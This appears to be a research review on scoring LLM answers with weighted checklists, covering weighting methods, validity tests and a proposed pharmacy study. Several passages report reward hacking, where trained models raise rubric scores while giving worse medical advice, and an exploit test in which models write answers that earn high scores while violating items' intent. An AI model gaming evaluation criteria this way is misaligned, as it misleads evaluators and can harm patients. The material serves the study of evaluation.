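Aich and colleagues took 60 expert-written lists and calculated what share of the score an answer could keep if it failed one core item and met all the others. The average of the worst cases for each list was 95%. Much of this may reflect the length of the lists, since an answer that failed one of twenty equally weighted items would keep 95% even if all of them were core. An answer that lacked only the warning about bleeding would keep 80% with equal weights and 44% if the warning had a weight of 5.

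Compensation matters more when a model can learn to exploit it. Before any training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured what a medical reward encourages by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same change as a harmless paraphrase caused. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with several rewards and tested it on HealthBench, scoring it separately on the items written for each case and on criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text.

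| Reward used in training | Case-specific items | Physicians' shared criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same items in groups, one verdict per group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Whole list, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Trained on the weighted sum, the model gained on the first test but lost more than half its score on the second. Grouping the same items recovered about a third of the loss, and scoring the whole list at once recovered 38%. So adding up the items separately caused part of the loss, but most of it remained under every rule. Giving partial credit within the rewritten groups worked about as well (36.3), which suggests that the all-or-nothing rule didn't cause the improvement. An AI judge produced both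 sets of scores, so they don't show that doctors would see the same decline. The decline also didn't appear on writing tasks, where training on the weighted sum raised the comparable measure by 16 points.

When item scores are added up, becoming more likely to meet an item raises the expected reward in proportion to that item's weight, whatever else the answer does. If a group of three items counts only when all three are met, the gain from improving one also depends on how often the model meets the other two. If it independently meets each of those 90% of the time, improving the third raises the group's expected score by 81% as much as it would if the other two were always met. If it meets each only half the time, the figure is 25%. A model that usually fails the difficult part of a group therefore gains little reward by perfecting the easy part.

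### Where the weights come from

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists four ways to set item weights. Designers can assign them, learn them from preference data, derive them from correlations between items, or adapt them during training. Items with equal weights can still differ in their influence on the total. Suppose a judge typically gives 0.9 to answers that meet one item and 0.1 to those that don't, but gives 0.6 and 0.4 on another item. In both cases the judge correctly gives higher scores to answers that meet the item, but the first item has four times as much effect on the total.

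Human graders sometimes override the sum of the item points. Rao and Callison-Burch had students' marks on four questions but not the points each item was worth, so they estimated the points by regression. On three questions, the items explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks, and most items were worth close to one or two points. On the other question, the items explained only 54%. The teaching assistants had adjusted 17% of the marks on that question by hand, and had given full marks to 13 answers without ticking any items.

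Expert weights can also conflict with other judgments of which items matter. Aich and colleagues had GPT-5.5 invent five expert personas for each task and vote on which items were essential. In 10 of the 48 lists they could score, the real experts' weights tended to be higher on items with fewer votes. Aich and colleagues call these lists backwards, but they are comparing real experts' weights with simulated experts' votes. The average rank correlation between weights and votes was also only 0.195, so some lists will show a negative correlation by chance.

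In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which equal weights let an answer that names the wrong capital of France outscore a correct one, because the wrong one has a heading and a friendly closing. To find better weights, they have a model compare two items at a time, in both orders, for importance to the user's request. They record each clear preference as a ratio $\alpha$ and each tie as 1, then calculate the weights that best fit all the comparisons.

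In the warfarin case, the model would presumably rank the warning above each minor item and treat the minor items as equal. With $\alpha = 3$, the warning gets 3/7 of the weight and each minor item gets 1/7, so B beats A by 5/7 to 4/7. With $\alpha = 2$, the answers tie. The comparisons determine which items matter more, but a person still has to choose $\alpha$, which sets how much more those items count.

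On six sets of answer pairs with preference labels, this method picked the preferred answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ separately for each set, which may overstate the gain. Asking the model to assign all the weights at once did worse than equal weights on two of the six sets. *From Structure to Validity* found no consistent gain from reweighting, but it started from lists that already had importance ratings from 1 to 5, so having some weights may help more than refining them.

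### Copies, correlations and two kinds of list

A developer who wants to stop near-copies from earning repeated credit can look for items whose verdicts rise and fall together. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives less weight to correlated items. If $\Sigma$ is the matrix of covariances between items and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, its weights are proportional to

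$$\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

This reduces double-counting but doesn't remove it. Suppose the three items on movement always get the same verdict, while all the other items are unrelated and vary equally. Each copy then gets $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, of an ordinary item's weight. Together the three count as 1.73 items instead of 3, so A leads B by 1.73 points, compared with 3 when every item has equal weight and 1 without the copies.

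Correlation is also an unreliable sign that two checklist items duplicate each other. Doctors who explain a diagnosis clearly may also tend to give the right dose, but an answer needs both. Whether a developer should want items to correlate depends on how the items relate to the construct.

Some items reflect the same underlying quality, which psychologists call reflective measurement. A fluent writer tends to avoid grammatical errors, choose natural words and link sentences well, so verdicts on these three items should correlate. An item that doesn't correlate with the others may be measuring something else. Removing one good item doesn't change which quality the remaining items measure.

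Other items jointly define the quality, which is called formative measurement. Safe advice for the warfarin user might consist of a warning about bleeding, a safer way to relieve the pain and a description of symptoms that need urgent care. An answer can contain any one of these without the others, so low correlations between the items are not a flaw. Removing an item changes what the score means. A single list can contain both kinds of item, for example three checks on fluency and five required facts.

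Internal consistency, which coefficients such as KR-20 measure, is therefore informative for a reflective list but can't serve as a general test. A modest value doesn't even imply mistakes in grading, as Zhu's science answers showed. A high value can be misleading too. For $n$ items that vary equally and have an average correlation of $\bar r$, the coefficient is

$$\frac{n\bar r}{1+(n-1)\bar r}$$

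Five unrelated items give a coefficient of 0. Adding two exact copies of one of them raises the average correlation to 1/7 and the coefficient to 0.54, although the copies add no new information. Aich and colleagues cite a 1991 paper in which Gregory Boyle discusses whether similar items indicate consistency or just redundancy.

Some rules for removing items make sense only for one kind of list. Malaquias Junior and colleagues remove an item from *Prosa* if the two top-scoring models fail it and the bottom-scoring model passes. On a reflective list, such an item is probably badly written or misjudged. On a formative list, it may describe a real requirement that strong models neglect, such as keeping the answer short. They also remove items that all 16 of their models pass, since these can't affect the ranking. But if a removed item checks for a vital warning, the benchmark can't penalize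 a future model that leaves the warning out.

### When an item's value depends on something else

An urgent tone helps when a user describes the signs of a stroke, but it may needlessly frighten someone with a mild cold. Let $u$ be 1 if the tone is urgent and $e$ be 1 if the situation is an emergency. Suppose urgency is worth 2 points in an emergency and costs 1 point otherwise. Its value is then

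$$V = 3ue - u$$

A sum with one fixed weight for urgency can't reproduce the interaction term $ue$, because the weight would have to be 2 for some users and −1 for others.

A conditional item can capture an interaction. "The tone is urgent if the user describes an emergency, and calm otherwise" needs only one positive weight, because the judge accounts for the interaction when deciding the verdict. But the author has to foresee the condition. For example, if a user who has frequent panic attacks describes the start of another, an urgent tone could make it worse, even if the symptoms sound like an emergency. If the author didn't think of that case, the item rewards the wrong tone.

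Evaluators must also decide what to do when an item doesn't apply. Suppose an answer meets three of four applicable items, and a fifth is irrelevant. Its score is 0.75 if evaluators leave out the fifth item, 0.8 if they count it as met, and 0.6 if they count it as failed. *MBABench-2.0* leaves out inapplicable items and keeps each category's total weight the same, so the remaining items in that category count for more.

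### GEAR: prerequisites between items

Some items deserve credit only if the answer meets another item. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, give the example of a normal potassium reading of 3.9. One item gives credit for explaining that the reading is normal, and another for concluding that low potassium is unlikely to be the main cause of the symptoms. An answer that misreads the result could still reach the right conclusion by luck, and a plain sum would give it full credit for the second item.

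Their method, GEAR, has a model map such links from the question and the list before anyone grades an answer. The judge then gives each item a score $p_i$ from 0 to 1, and GEAR reduces it if the items it depends on are in doubt:

$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

Here $j$ runs over the items that item $i$ depends on, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of item $i$'s credit that remains if item $j$ fails. Lv and colleagues set it at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that must hold for the item to be relevant. If the judge gives the potassium conclusion 0.9 but the explanation only 0.1, the conclusion counts for 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 0.25. If both score 0.9, it counts for 0.83. GEAR then takes the usual weighted sum of these adjusted scores.

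Lv and colleagues measured the errors of a plain sum in cases where an item seemed to hold but its condition didn't. On average, the item still moved the plain sum by 9.2% of the available points, compared with 0.3% under GEAR. GEAR was bound to do well on that test because it used GEAR's own links and scores. In 300 cases that people had labelled, the figures were 8.2% and 1.0%. But GEAR also removed credit that answers deserved. Where both the item and its condition held, it kept 65% of the item's score in the labelled cases and only 27% in the larger test.

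Models trained with GEAR still did better than models trained on a plain sum. The average score across medical, writing and legal benchmarks rose from 66.4 to 72.6 for a Qwen model and from 66.6 to 73.9 for a Llama model. Randomly rearranging the links gave no gain, so the content of the links mattered. Writing the conditions into the items and using a plain sum produced slightly over half of GEAR's improvement, which supports the use of conditional items. But the benchmarks also use checklists, so these gains may be partly circular.

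An all-or-nothing version, which gave no credit for an item if its prerequisite failed, scored about 64 for both models, worse than the plain sum. Lv and colleagues suggest that this version discards valid credit when the judge makes mistakes. The groups in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* may have avoided this problem because the judge gave one verdict on each group, so an error on one item didn't automatically cancel the others.

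The links can also be wrong in dangerous ways. Lv and colleagues gave the model that draws the links an example in which an item on whether the answer mentions the patient's pregnancy activates a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. Under the formula, an answer that overlooks the pregnancy and recommends the drug would escape the penalty. The penalty should be active whenever the patient is pregnant. People who checked 180 links considered 92% valid, but their check couldn't find links the model had missed.

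GEAR can reduce an item's effect but not reverse it, so a list would need separate items to reward urgency in emergencies and penalize it elsewhere. GEAR also can't treat two items as alternatives. If either of two treatments would be enough, a list with an item for each gives more credit to an answer that recommends both than to one that recommends only one.

### Weights are choices between values and people

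Better statistics can't settle every question about weights. Giving the bleeding warning a weight of 5 means that avoiding a rare but serious harm matters more than four pieces of everyday help. Few people would object to that, but people may reasonably disagree about how much completeness is worth compared with brevity, or frankness compared with reassurance.

These choices also divide people. Suppose a long explanation is worth 2 points to someone with a new diagnosis and costs 1 point for someone who has managed the illness for years. If a share $p$ of users are new patients, the average value is

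$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

The average favours the explanation if more than a third of users are new patients. A positive weight gives experienced patients answers they find too long, and a negative weight gives new patients too little help. Learning the weight from preference data doesn't avoid the choice, since the learned weight depends on whose preferences the developer collected. Finance experts who set the weights for a spreadsheet benchmark likewise decide how much an auditor's needs count relative to those of a manager who wants a quick answer.

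A holistic judge makes such trade-offs too, but doesn't state them. If it prefers A to B in the warfarin case, a reader can't tell whether it missed the danger or gave it too little weight. A checklist shows that A failed the warning item and how many points it lost, and anyone can recalculate the result with other weights. A clinic that disagrees with a weight of 5 can see that any weight above 2 would still favour B on the original list. But a visible weight still needs to be justified, and the case for one above 2 depends on how likely and how serious the bleeding is, and on how much the patient would give up to avoid it.

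## How can one test whether a summed score measures the intended quality?

A clinic that has settled its weights still doesn't know whether answers with higher totals are better for patients. Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing, argued in 2013 that researchers validate a particular interpretation and use of a score, not the score itself. His approach is to write down the reasoning that leads from a performance to a decision, then look for evidence against each step. For the clinic, the reasoning might run:

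1. The judge's verdicts on the items are correct.
2. Another capable judge, or another set of equally good items, would have given much the same total.
3. An answer with a higher total is more useful to the patient, including in ways that no item mentions.
4. The clinic can therefore send out any answer that scores at least 0.8.

Kane calls these steps scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. Studies of agreement between judges mostly test generalization. Whether the total measures the intended quality depends on extrapolation, which gets much less attention.

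An AI judge can be good enough for ranking essays but not for deciding which ones pass. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve AI judges marked 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge's marks correlated with human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, so the judges look interchangeable for ranking. But the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest averaged 189 below. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays even though humans had passed them. Correcting its average with 100 human-marked essays cut that share to 10%, but it then passed 16% of all the essays even though humans had failed them.

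### Coverage

The simplest check on a list is to ask experts whether each item belongs there. C. H. Lawshe proposed a measure for this in 1975, the content validity ratio. If $n$ of $N$ experts call an item essential, the ratio is

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

If nine of ten doctors call the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen essential, its ratio is (9 − 5)/5, or 0.8. An item on sleeping positions that two of them call essential gets −0.6. Small panels are more likely to produce high ratios by chance. If experts decided by tossing coins, an item would get 0.6 or more 19% of the time with five experts and about 5% with ten.

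A list is suspect if items with low ratios account for much of its total weight. But the ratio can't reveal that an item is missing. Aich and colleagues damaged the 60 expert-written lists in their study in known ways and had their simulated experts vote on the items again. Replacing items with surface targets, such as a keyword or a minimum length, lowered the average ratio sharply, but deleting half of the items left it about the same. Experts should therefore write down what a good answer needs before they see the list. If several of them independently name a point that no item covers, that is stronger evidence against the list than one inessential item.

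*RIFT*, by Qi, Dickens and colleagues, sorts the faults of real checklists into eight types. The examples below are mostly adapted from Aich and colleagues' guide for a later version.

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Subjective | A summary must be "clear", with nothing to show what counts as clear |
| Bundled | One item requires a summary to be accurate, complete, concise and engaging |
| Ungrounded | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the judge has no correct totals |
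| Misaligned or rigid | A haiku must include five academic citations |
| Missing | The user wants a subject line, but the items cover only tone and grammar |
| Hackable | Points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Low signal | Answers of clearly different quality get nearly the same total |
| Redundant | Separate items for clear writing, clarity of prose and ease of understanding |

The later version has nine types. It separates misaligned items from rigid ones, drops low signal and adds bad weighting.

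Human annotators who looked for the eight faults agreed in 87% of cases, with an average kappa of 0.64, so one person's audit isn't enough. AI models are much less consistent. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) had five models inspect the 1,135 physician-written items of HealthBench Professional, a set of clinical chats. Individual models called 11.4% to 29.6% of the items bundled. When the models judged which items had a given fault, the average kappa between them was 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault, although the same models reached 0.74 to 0.88 when they used the items to grade answers.

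Dixit and Hosseini also tested whether bundling several parts into one checklist item affects scores. They split bundled items into equal parts and had the same judge regrade the same answers. Splitting should lower scores on items that ask for "at least one of the following", because one part earns full credit, and raise scores on items that ask for "all of the following", because a partial answer earns nothing. As predicted, in the affected conversations, splitting the first kind lowered scores by 8 to 16 points out of 100, and splitting the second raised them by 19. The ranking of six models stayed the same. Bundling therefore undermines a claim like "this model meets 60% of the requirements" more than a claim that one model beats another.

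The original wording may also have been right, for example where either of two treatments is enough. Dixit and Hosseini leave clinicians to decide whether it was.

### Do the items measure different things?

A twenty-item checklist may measure only one thing if the judge bases every verdict on an overall impression. Psychologists call this the halo effect. It is hard to measure because good answers tend to meet many requirements, so the verdicts would be somewhat correlated even without it.

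*LLM Judges as Raters* dealt with this by first removing the part of each mark that a statistical model could predict from the quality of the essay, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the grader. It then measured halo as the average correlation between criteria in what remained. Veerendra Sunkavalli, who ran the audit, preregistered a comparison between AI judges on the Brazilian essays and trained people on two sets of American essays. The AI judges showed more halo. He later had the AI judges mark the American essays on the same traits as the people, and fitted one model to all the marks on each set.

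| Comparison | Halo of AI judges | Halo of trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Registered: different essays and criteria | 0.26 on average | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Same essays and traits, first set | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays and traits, second set | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

When AI judges and people used the same instrument, no AI judge on either set showed a stronger halo effect than the human grader with the stronger effect. The registered comparison had not separated differences between graders from differences in the essays, language and criteria.

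That isn't the whole explanation, because the people's figures also changed a lot even though their marks were the same. The new model estimated each essay's quality from eleven AI judges and only two people, so the AI judges' shared view probably dominated the estimate. A person who thought better of an essay than the AI judges did would then have marks above the prediction on every trait, which looks like halo even if that person is right. When the model used only people's marks, it would have counted much of their shared view as essay quality instead of halo. So neither comparison is neutral. Sunkavalli calls the question unresolved and notes that he ran the second check only after he knew the first result.

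Marking each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the median halo among six cheap judges, from 0.31 to 0.16.

Evaluators can check a checklist with a test that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. Two judges' verdicts on the same item should correlate more strongly than one judge's verdicts on different items. Suppose two judges' verdicts on whether answers warn about bleeding correlate at 0.5, but each judge's verdicts on that item and on an item about gentle movement correlate at 0.7. The verdicts then seem to reflect each judge's general impression more than the named requirement. To confirm this, evaluators can delete only the bleeding warning from some answers. If a judge's verdict on gentle movement also changes, the judge isn't grading the items separately.

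### Does the judge's overall verdict follow from its item scores?

When a judge gives both item scores and an overall mark, the two should be related. Benjamin Feuer and colleagues introduced a measure of this, schematic adherence, in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025). It is the share of the variation in overall marks that a regression on the judge's own item scores can explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \hat h_i)^2}{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2}$$

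Here $h_i$ is the overall mark for answer $i$, $\hat h_i$ is the mark the regression predicts from the item scores, and $\bar h$ is the average mark. A value of 1 means the item scores fully determine the overall mark.

Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, treat a low $R^2$ as a sign of bias, which they define as a systematic deviation from the ideal judgment caused by factors outside the rubric. They calculate $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, which is 0.71 when the items explain half of the variation, and use it to decide how far to compress the judge's scores and how much random noise to add. This makes sense for a developer who trusts the rubric, but it assumes that the rubric captures the intended quality, which is the question here. A judge would count as biased if it marked down the photo-recovery advice for its conflicting steps,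 because no item covered them.

A low value has at least three possible causes:

- *Bias.* The overall mark may respond to length or confident wording. The part that the items don't explain would then follow those features.
- *Noise.* The overall mark may vary from run to run. If repeated runs have a reliability of 0.8 and the items explain 50% of the variation, 20% is random and at most 30% is stable but unexplained. Errors in the item scores account for some of that 30%.
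- *A missing quality.* The judge may have noticed something real. The unexplained part would then predict the overall ratings of people who never saw the judge's marks.

A plain weighted sum can't reproduce a judge that fails any answer without the bleeding warning, so Feuer and colleagues include interactions between items in the regression. But twenty yes/no items have 190 pairs, which makes 210 predictors in all. With 250 answers, such a regression would explain about 84% of the variation in pure noise, so $R^2$ has to be computed on answers not used to fit the regression.

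A high value also does not show that the list is complete. Sadler says many human markers decide on an overall mark and then adjust the item scores to match. A judge that did this would adhere perfectly even to an incomplete list.

### Does an overall score add information?

A more direct test uses people's overall ratings, collected without the list. Let $H$ be the average rating of an answer, $S$ the summed score and $A$ the overall mark of a holistic AI judge that hasn't seen the list. Researchers first predict $H$ from $S$ alone, then add $A$:

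$$H = a + bS + cA + \text{error}$$

They fit the equation on some tasks and measure its accuracy on others. If $A$ improves the prediction, the summed score leaves out something people respond to.

How much $A$ can add depends on how strongly the three scores correlate. With $r$ for each correlation, the share of the variation in $H$ that the two scores explain together is

$$R^2 = \frac{r_{SH}^2 + r_{AH}^2 - 2\,r_{SH}\,r_{AH}\,r_{SA}}{1 - r_{SA}^2}$$

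In an invented example, the summed score $S$ correlates with people's ratings at 0.5 and $A$ at 0.55, and the two AI scores correlate with each other at 0.6. $S$ alone explains 25% of the variation in people's ratings, and $S$ and $A$ together explain 35%.

Part of that gain could come from averaging out noise. Suppose a second judge fills in the same list, its total also correlates with people's ratings at 0.5, and the two totals correlate at 0.7. Together the two totals explain 29%, although the second measures nothing new. Only the remaining 6 points of the holistic judge's gain suggest that the judge responded to something outside the list. A fair test therefore compares the gain from adding a holistic mark with the gain from adding a second summed score, preferably from the same model.

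People and the holistic judge may also both favor long answers, so researchers should repeat the comparison with answer length in both equations. If the gain disappears, they have to decide whether the extra length was useful.

Researchers can leave out AI judges where experts have both filled in the list and given overall ratings, as they did for InFoBench. They would predict one expert's overall rating from a second expert's item verdicts, then test whether adding a third expert's overall rating improves the prediction more than adding that expert's item verdicts. If it did, that would suggest a gap in the list, because AI judges' mistakes could not have caused the difference.

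### Edits that leave the items alone

Regression can't easily separate coherence from everything else that differs between two answers, but editing a single answer can. A researcher can take an answer that meets every checklist item and shuffle its paragraphs, or insert a sentence that contradicts its main advice, so that every item still deserves a yes. An accurate judge's summed score will then stay the same, but people's ratings may change.

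Ratings might fall simply because any inserted sentence makes a text worse. The contradictory version should therefore be compared with one that has a harmless sentence of the same length in the same place. Different people should rate the two versions, since someone who reads both will spot the edit. If ratings of the contradictory version are clearly lower, the checklist misses something people care about. If they aren't, readers may not care about the contradiction, or they may have overlooked it, which is worrying in medical advice. An expert who knows where the contradiction is can tell which explanation is right.

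How much the gap matters depends not only on the size of the fall but also on how often the flaw occurs and how the score is used. If contradictions lower ratings by 1.5 points on a five-point scale but occur in 2% of real answers, they lower a model's average by only 0.03 points. That hardly affects a leaderboard, but a clinic may find contradictions in 2% of answers unacceptable.

If the AI judge's total falls even though every requirement is still met, some of its verdicts are wrong, probably because its overall impression affected them. The drop therefore doesn't show that the list measures the intended quality.

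*A Judge Should Know What Changed* explains that such tests need both harmless and harmful edits, because a judge could pass a test with only harmless edits by never changing its verdict, or one with only harmful edits by always changing it. The study tested whether judges detect when a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all basins, and others made the claim stronger, for example by removing "may" or adding "substantially". All seven judges were less sensitive to the stronger wording than to the wider scope, by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. To reduce the risk of measuring only a model's agreement with itself, people decided which edits should change the verdict, and the models that wrote, checked and judged the edits came from three different families.

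### Outcomes, and AI raters as a substitute

If a checklist is meant to measure how useful advice is, the most convincing evidence is whether the advice worked, such as whether a user recovered lost photos or a patient avoided a dangerous combination of drugs. The case for the checklist is much weaker if answers with higher total scores do not lead to better results.

The test must compare answers to the same problem, because easy problems produce both high scores and good results. The cleanest design randomly gives each user one of two answers with different total scores, but it needs many users. For example, a study needs nearly 400 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of recovered photos from 50% to 60%. For medical advice, randomly giving people an answer known to be worse would be unethical unless both answers are safe. Outcomes also depend on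 whether people follow the advice and on luck, as with court results for legal briefs.

Expert ratings and outcomes are expensive, so developers may check a checklist against other AI judges instead. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* They studied emotional support, where people's ratings of a conversation correlate with one another at only about 0.45, and argue that such ratings can't serve as the standard for a score. They rely instead on agreement between judges from different model families, replication of the findings by judges other than the main one, and correct ranking of older and newer models whose order is known.

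The paper reports a correlation of 0.84 for its five AI judges as a group and places this at or above the human ceiling. But single judges reached only 0.47 to 0.63, and the Spearman–Brown formula turns an average of 0.52 into 0.84 for five judges. If 0.45 is the correlation between two people, the same formula gives 0.80 for five people. Most of the apparent advantage would then come from pooling the AI ratings but not the human ones.

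Agreement with people was much lower. On real support conversations, the rubric's scores correlated at about 0.40 with participants' ratings of themselves. That figure is inflated, because its formula handles ties badly and most participants rated themselves near the top. Kendall's tau, which corrects for ties, was 0.15. Neither this low correlation nor the agreement between AI judges proves whether the rubric is valid, because self-ratings are a weak standard and AI judges can share errors. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't replace a trial in which people use the same rubric.

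The scores for individual qualities were more useful than their average. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, restraint in giving advice fell by 2.44 points on a ten-point scale, but the average over nine qualities fell by only 0.32, so anyone who validated only the average would have missed the drop in restraint. Instructing GPT-5 to listen instead of solving the problem raised its restraint score by 3.46 points.

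### PReMISE: several tests on the same lists

Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) combined several of these tests in *PReMISE*. They audited reusable lists, which apply to many prompts, from five existing methods and one of their own. They checked whether the items are well formed, whether judges agree, whether the list helps a judge predict which of two answers people preferred, and how easily an answer can earn a high score while violating an item's purpose.

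In the last test, one model reads an item and writes an answer meant to exploit it. A judge scores the answer from 0 to 10. If the answer scores at least 7, another model, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the answer violates the item's intent.

| Source of the list | Average number of items | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Successful exploits | Preferences predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
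| AgentEval | 4.0 | 0.58 | 33% | 68.2% |
| Inverse CAI | 2.8 | 0.56 | 52% | 67.5% |
| AutoRule | 26.2 | 0.51 | 50% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 5.8 | 0.36 | 44% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 20.0 | 0.32 | 30% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, first version | 20.0 | 0.53 | 46% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, items chosen to fit preferences | 20.0 | 0.50 | 43% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, items reworded against exploits | 18.0 | 0.52 | 36% | 64.9% |

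No list did best on every test. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement between judges, but it was the hardest to exploit and predicted preferences best. A developer who looked only at accuracy wouldn't notice that its items applied to only 3% of prompts on the dataset where Roy and colleagues measured this. Inverse CAI had almost the highest agreement and was the easiest to exploit.

Rewording the items cut successful exploits from 46% to 36% but left the accuracy of predictions unchanged. These rates are approximate because, in a validation sample, people confirmed only 73% of the exploits that the checking model flagged.

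The preference test is similar to the test of added information, since it measures whether a judge makes better predictions with a list than without one. For Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three judges, even the PReMISE list chosen to fit preferences gave worse predictions than no list. But the preference test shows what a list adds to a holistic judgment, not what a holistic judgment adds to a summed score. Another limitation is that the labels in UltraFeedback, one of the four preference datasets, come from an AI model. The audit also doesn't test coherence or later outcomes, so the advice about deleted photos could still get full marks on a list that passes all four parts.

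### A feasible study

The clinic could test its list with about 200 hours of expert time. It should first write down the claim, for example that when two answers to the same medication question have different totals, pharmacists would consider the higher-scoring answer more useful.

The clinic takes 200 real questions and collects three answers to each from different models, which makes 600 answers and 600 pairs of answers to the same question. At least one model should be newer than any whose answers the checklist's writers had seen. The clinic should ask every model for both short and long answers, so that length isn't a proxy for quality.

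**Raters.** Twelve pharmacists give overall ratings from 1 to 5 without ever seeing the checklist. Each answer gets three ratings, which takes about 90 hours in total at three minutes per rating. Twelve other pharmacists fill in the checklist, two for each answer. This takes 100 hours at five minutes per checklist, which is close to the median in JudgmentBench. The first group also rates two edited versions of 60 answers, one with a contradiction and one with a harmless sentence, which takes another 18 hours. No pharmacist rates both versions of the same answer.

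With AI judges, one model fills in the checklist. A second model, from a different family, gives each answer an overall mark without seeing the checklist. It also fills in the checklist, in separate calls. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family, so a second model from the same family would probably repeat more of the first model's errors.

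The main test compares how often two equations pick the answer that the pharmacists rated higher, on questions left out of the fitting. Both equations use the first model's total. One adds the second model's total, and the other adds the second model's overall mark. The difference in their accuracy is the gain from judging the answer as a whole. If the equations disagree on a quarter of the pairs, the 95% interval for this difference extends about 4 percentage points either way, or somewhat more because pairs share questions and answers.

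The pharmacists' item verdicts help locate a fault. If the totals from those verdicts predict the overall ratings much better than the AI judge's totals do, the clinic needs a better judge. If they predict the ratings no better, the list or its weights are the more likely problem.

The clinic sets its decision rule before it sees any results. Here it treats a gain of less than 5 points as too small to matter.

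| 95% interval for the gain | Decision |
|---|---|
| Entirely below 5 points | Use the summed score alone to rank answers |
| Entirely above 0 and reaching 5 points or more | Revise the list, or report an overall verdict beside the total |
| Anything else | Collect more questions before deciding |

The first row also requires the total to match the pharmacists' choice at least nearly as often as the overall mark does. Without this requirement, a checklist that predicts nothing could pass because the holistic judge predicts nothing either. If the contradictory versions are rated at least half a point below the harmless ones, the clinic adds a separate check for contradictions, whatever the main result.

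Passing this test would justify ranking answers to the same question. Comparing two closely matched models is harder. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good*, the median improvement reported in studies was 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 5, while the noise on the benchmarks it measured ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points.

Sending answers to patients without review needs even stronger evidence. Pharmacists would have to look for dangerous advice among the answers that pass the threshold. Even if they found none in 300, the true rate could be as high as 1%.

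The result also applies only to the model versions the clinic tested. In Sunkavalli's audit, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6 as the judge lowered essay marks by an average of 133 points out of 1,000. For four of the five version changes he studied, regrading the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect the change. The clinic could therefore keep 20 of its answers and regrade them whenever the judge changes. If the clinic trains a model on the list, it also needs new ratings from the pharmacists.
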